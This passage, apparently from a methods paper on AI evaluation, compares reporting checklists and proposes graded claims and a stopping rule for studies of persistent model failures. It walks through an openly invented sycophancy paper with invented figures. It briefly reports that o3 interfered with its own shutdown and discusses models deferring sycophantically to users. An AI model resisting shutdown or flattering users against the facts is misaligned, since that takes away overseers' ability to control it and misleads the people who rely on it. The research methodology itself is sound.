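STREAM is the most useful guide to defining the terms of the claim. Its request for evidence that would overturn the conclusion takes little work to meet, and *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), which tests whether models with tools make unsupported claims, nearly meets it. The paper reports that a Gemma model made no such claims, but points out that this test used sampling settings chosen for a Qwen model instead of those Google recommends. It also explains what each possible result of a rerun with Google's settings would show, so a reviewer can judge how easily the finding of zero could be overturned.

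VERSIO-AI is the quickest of the three to apply. It estimates that reporting its core items (model version, the kind of capability claimed, and whether reasoning was on) takes about 500 characters. It wants journals to reject papers that omit any of these items, but a separate specification from the same team would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date, and the team has not yet reconciled the two rules. For a claim about persistence, the test date matters more than the kind of capability, because without the date a reader can't tell which later models the researchers could have tried.

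A paper can satisfy all three lists and still be wrong. VERSIO-AI checks whether authors describe their prompting, not whether the prompting was good, and STREAM likewise covers only the quality of reporting. Carlini and colleagues call their items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defences would pass every one. Lists also need revision as methods change. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) added steps to the 2019 list for defences that adjust themselves while running, and found that none of the defences it tested was significantly better than a fixed one.

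None of the three lists calls for a measured hit rate, a limit on side effects set before the search, or a date on which the claim lapses. The 2019 list comes closest to the first, since it includes a check that a new attack works on weak models, but that check doesn't measure how often the whole search succeeds. VERSIO-AI calls for conclusions that match the evidence, but no list specifies which wording a given amount of searching would justify. The four steps are meant to fill that last gap. They are untested, whereas *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three developers' reports, partly to learn which of its recommendations are hard to follow.

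### A worked review

The paper reviewed here is invented. It tests two models, A and B, on 50 factual questions. For each question, the user states a wrong answer and asks the model to confirm it, and a third model judges whether the tested model gave in. The paper then tries four one-sentence instructions, running each question once per instruction. It finds no statistically significant improvement and concludes that "no prompt fixes sycophancy in language models".

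| Instruction | A gave in, of 50 | B gave in, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 35 |
| Do not be sycophantic | 27 | 38 |
| Be honest and accurate | 29 | 34 |
| Think step by step | 28 | 33 |
| Disregard the user's opinion | 22 | 31 |

The conclusion is worded at step 4, for all prompts and all language models, but the evidence belongs at step 2.

Testing only four instructions is a bigger problem than asking only 50 questions. Even under the best instruction, the failure rate on questions like these is at least 32% for A and 49% for B, with 95% confidence. If a fix has to bring the rate below 10%, 50 questions are enough to show that none of the four instructions does so, but even a thousand wouldn't show whether a fifth would.

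The small sample undermines the statement about significance. Suppose that telling A to disregard the user's opinion corrected 14 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. The p-value is 0.12, but the 95% interval runs from 1 point worse to 33 points better. This result supports the claim that the instruction did not fix the failure, but not the claim that it did not help.

The most serious gap is that all four prompts are short instructions, although a different kind of prompt has already worked on a similar failure. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and measured how often each gave an answer when the user leaned towards it and when the user leaned away from it. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies, so 0 means the user's opinion had no effect and 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the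 user leaned towards it. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic only partly reduced sycophancy in some models and increased it in Llama 4 Scout.

They then gave the models ten worked examples. In each one, the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and if it ignored the user, before giving its answer. This brought the score close to zero in most models. For users who sounded fairly sure, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07, so the ratio fell from about 9 to about 1.2. Gemma 3 4B still followed users who sounded certain, with a score of 0.37, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and tended to disagree with them.

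Those questions had no correct answers, so the prompt may not work on factual ones. But testing it on factual questions takes only 100 model calls, and the claim that no prompt fixes the failure requires testing the best published prompt.

The invented paper also tests only cases where the user is wrong, as the persuasion experiments do, so a prompt that made the models contradict everybody would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) takes its title from the danger that a model trained or told to resist users may also stop learning from them. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that their models still gave a mix of yes and no answers, and that Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence. The invented paper needs a similar check to identify a genuine fix, and the simplest would be a matching set of questions on which the user is right.

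The users also all apply pressure in the same way. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on eight versions of the same situations. Users who asked for reassurance or expressed distress often got more agreement, while an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. This effect of the instruction is more encouraging than Bhalla and Gligorić's result, so whether a plain instruction helps seems to depend on the models and the kind of question. A test of two models under one style of pressure can't settle whether it helps in general.

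The same study shows how to check a model used as a judge. People labelled 500 of the replies by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 86.4%. The invented paper includes no such check. If its judge wrongly flags 10% of good replies, even a perfect prompt would appear to fail 10% of the time, and the paper would report that the failure persists.

| Gap | Cheapest way to close it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
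| No definition of "fixes" | State a threshold and compare the results with it | No new data |
| No model versions, date or settings | Add two sentences | No new data |
| Claim covers all language models | Name the two models in the claim | No new data |
| Only short instructions | Run the ten-example prompt | 100 calls |
| Nobody studied the failures | Read the 53 replies that gave in under the best instruction and write a prompt against the commonest cause | A few hours and 100 calls |
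| The user is always wrong | Add 50 questions on which the user is right, with and without each instruction | 500 calls |
| One style of pressure | Try three others, with no instruction and with the best one | 600 calls |
| Unchecked judge | Have two people label 100 replies | About a day |
| Search of unknown quality | Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the ten-example prompt to reduce sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout with four attempts | A day or two |

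The first seven rows require 1,300 calls and a few hours of reading. The last row is a single positive control, so it can't yield a useful hit rate. But if the colleague fails, that will show that four attempts can easily miss a fix that exists.

If the authors do no further work, their data support this claim, with exact version names in place of A and B:

> In June 2026 we tested models A and B with reasoning off. When a user asserted a wrong answer to a factual question, A gave in on 60% of 50 questions and B on 70%, according to an automatic judge that we did not check. None of the four one-sentence instructions we tried brought the rate below 44% in A or 62% in B. We did not test prompts with worked examples.

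If the ten-example prompt works, the original claim is false, but the paper is better because it shows which kind of prompt succeeds where the obvious ones fail. If the prompt doesn't work, the claim stays at step 2 but covers a much stronger prompt. Testing more models would widen the claim without moving it up a step. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how question wording affects sycophancy, covers 106 models, so two is a small number even for this topic.

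### Objections to high standards

These demands should not delay most early warnings. An early warning is usually a step 1 claim, that a model did something alarming, and one well-documented case is enough to support it. For example, Palisade could report that o3 interfered with its shutdown without knowing whether any instruction would prevent this. Researchers can publish at any step if they word the claim to match their evidence. For claims that a model is unable to do something, a demanding standard delays reassurance rather than warnings, which is the safer mistake.

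The objection is still partly right. A modest claim attracts less attention, and a developer may ignore a failure if researchers admit that it might have an easy fix. But if a group overclaims and an outsider finds a working prompt within a week, people may take the group's next warning less seriously. It is better to publish at step 1 or 2 straight away and continue the search afterwards.

A second complaint is that academics lack model weights and computing power. Gringras and Salahshoor share this worry about testing the best models, and fear that eventually only a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry may be able to do it. They suggest that funders pay for API access, though they have not estimated how much this would help.

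Steps 1 and 2, and a search over prompts in step 3, need only ordinary API access. A small budget is acceptable if the team states it, because the claim then applies only to that budget. A reviewer should not demand fine-tuning experiments from a team whose claim concerns prompts. The team can test fine-tuning on an open-weight model or leave that question to someone with fine-tuning access.

The hardest objection to answer is that a reviewer can always name one more mitigation. Carlini and colleagues faced the same problem with attacks. Under their rule, an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the conditions the defence was designed for. An attack outside those conditions may be valuable research, but it does not refute the claim made for the defence. Likewise, a mitigation outside the stated class, or with side effects above the stated limit, does not refute a persistence claim.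 At step 2, a further mitigation is a suggestion for future work because the claim does not cover it.

### A rule for stopping

At step 3, the authors do claim something about mitigations they never tried, so they and the reviewer need to agree on when to stop. The following rule is a new proposal, although parts of it come from the work on image classifiers. Its numbers are starting points for discussion.

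1. Before searching, the authors deposit a dated plan that fixes the class of mitigations, the budget, the threshold for a fix, the acceptable side effects and the held-out tasks.
2. They log every attempt in the order they made it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* sets an example here by presenting each attack in the order the team developed it, without tidying the story afterwards. A reviewer can then see whether later attempts responded to earlier failures.
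3. They stop when the budget runs out. If the second half of the budget still lowered the best failure rate by more than, say, 5 points on fresh tasks, they must report that the search was still improving.
4. The reviewers may name up to three more mitigations from the stated class, each costing no more than 5% of the budget. The authors run them, and the review then closes.
5. The authors publish the practice tasks and invite outsiders to submit mitigations for 60 days. They score each entry on tasks that nobody outside the team has seen, and correct for the number of entries.
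6. The claim expires when the developer replaces or withdraws the tested model or releases its successor, and after six months in any case.

The open challenge helps most when authors may not want their own search to succeed. A challenge that nobody enters provides no evidence, so the authors should report how many people took part and roughly how long they spent. METR's idea of asking a second team to beat the first team's score is a smaller version of the same check, and it suits dangerous skills better because the tasks can stay private.

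An expired claim may still be true, but people should cite it as a result about an old model until somebody repeats the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applies the same principle to defences, since anyone who changes a defence after testing it has to test it again with attacks designed for the new version. Readers need to know when the tests took place to apply an expiry date, but only 18.4% of the full texts in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit gave a date.

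Renewing a claim for a new model takes less work than establishing it, because researchers can rerun every logged prompt automatically, perhaps within an hour. But those prompts were written in response to the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones. If all the prompts fail, the researchers have a step 2 claim about the new model, and they need a fresh search to reach step 3.
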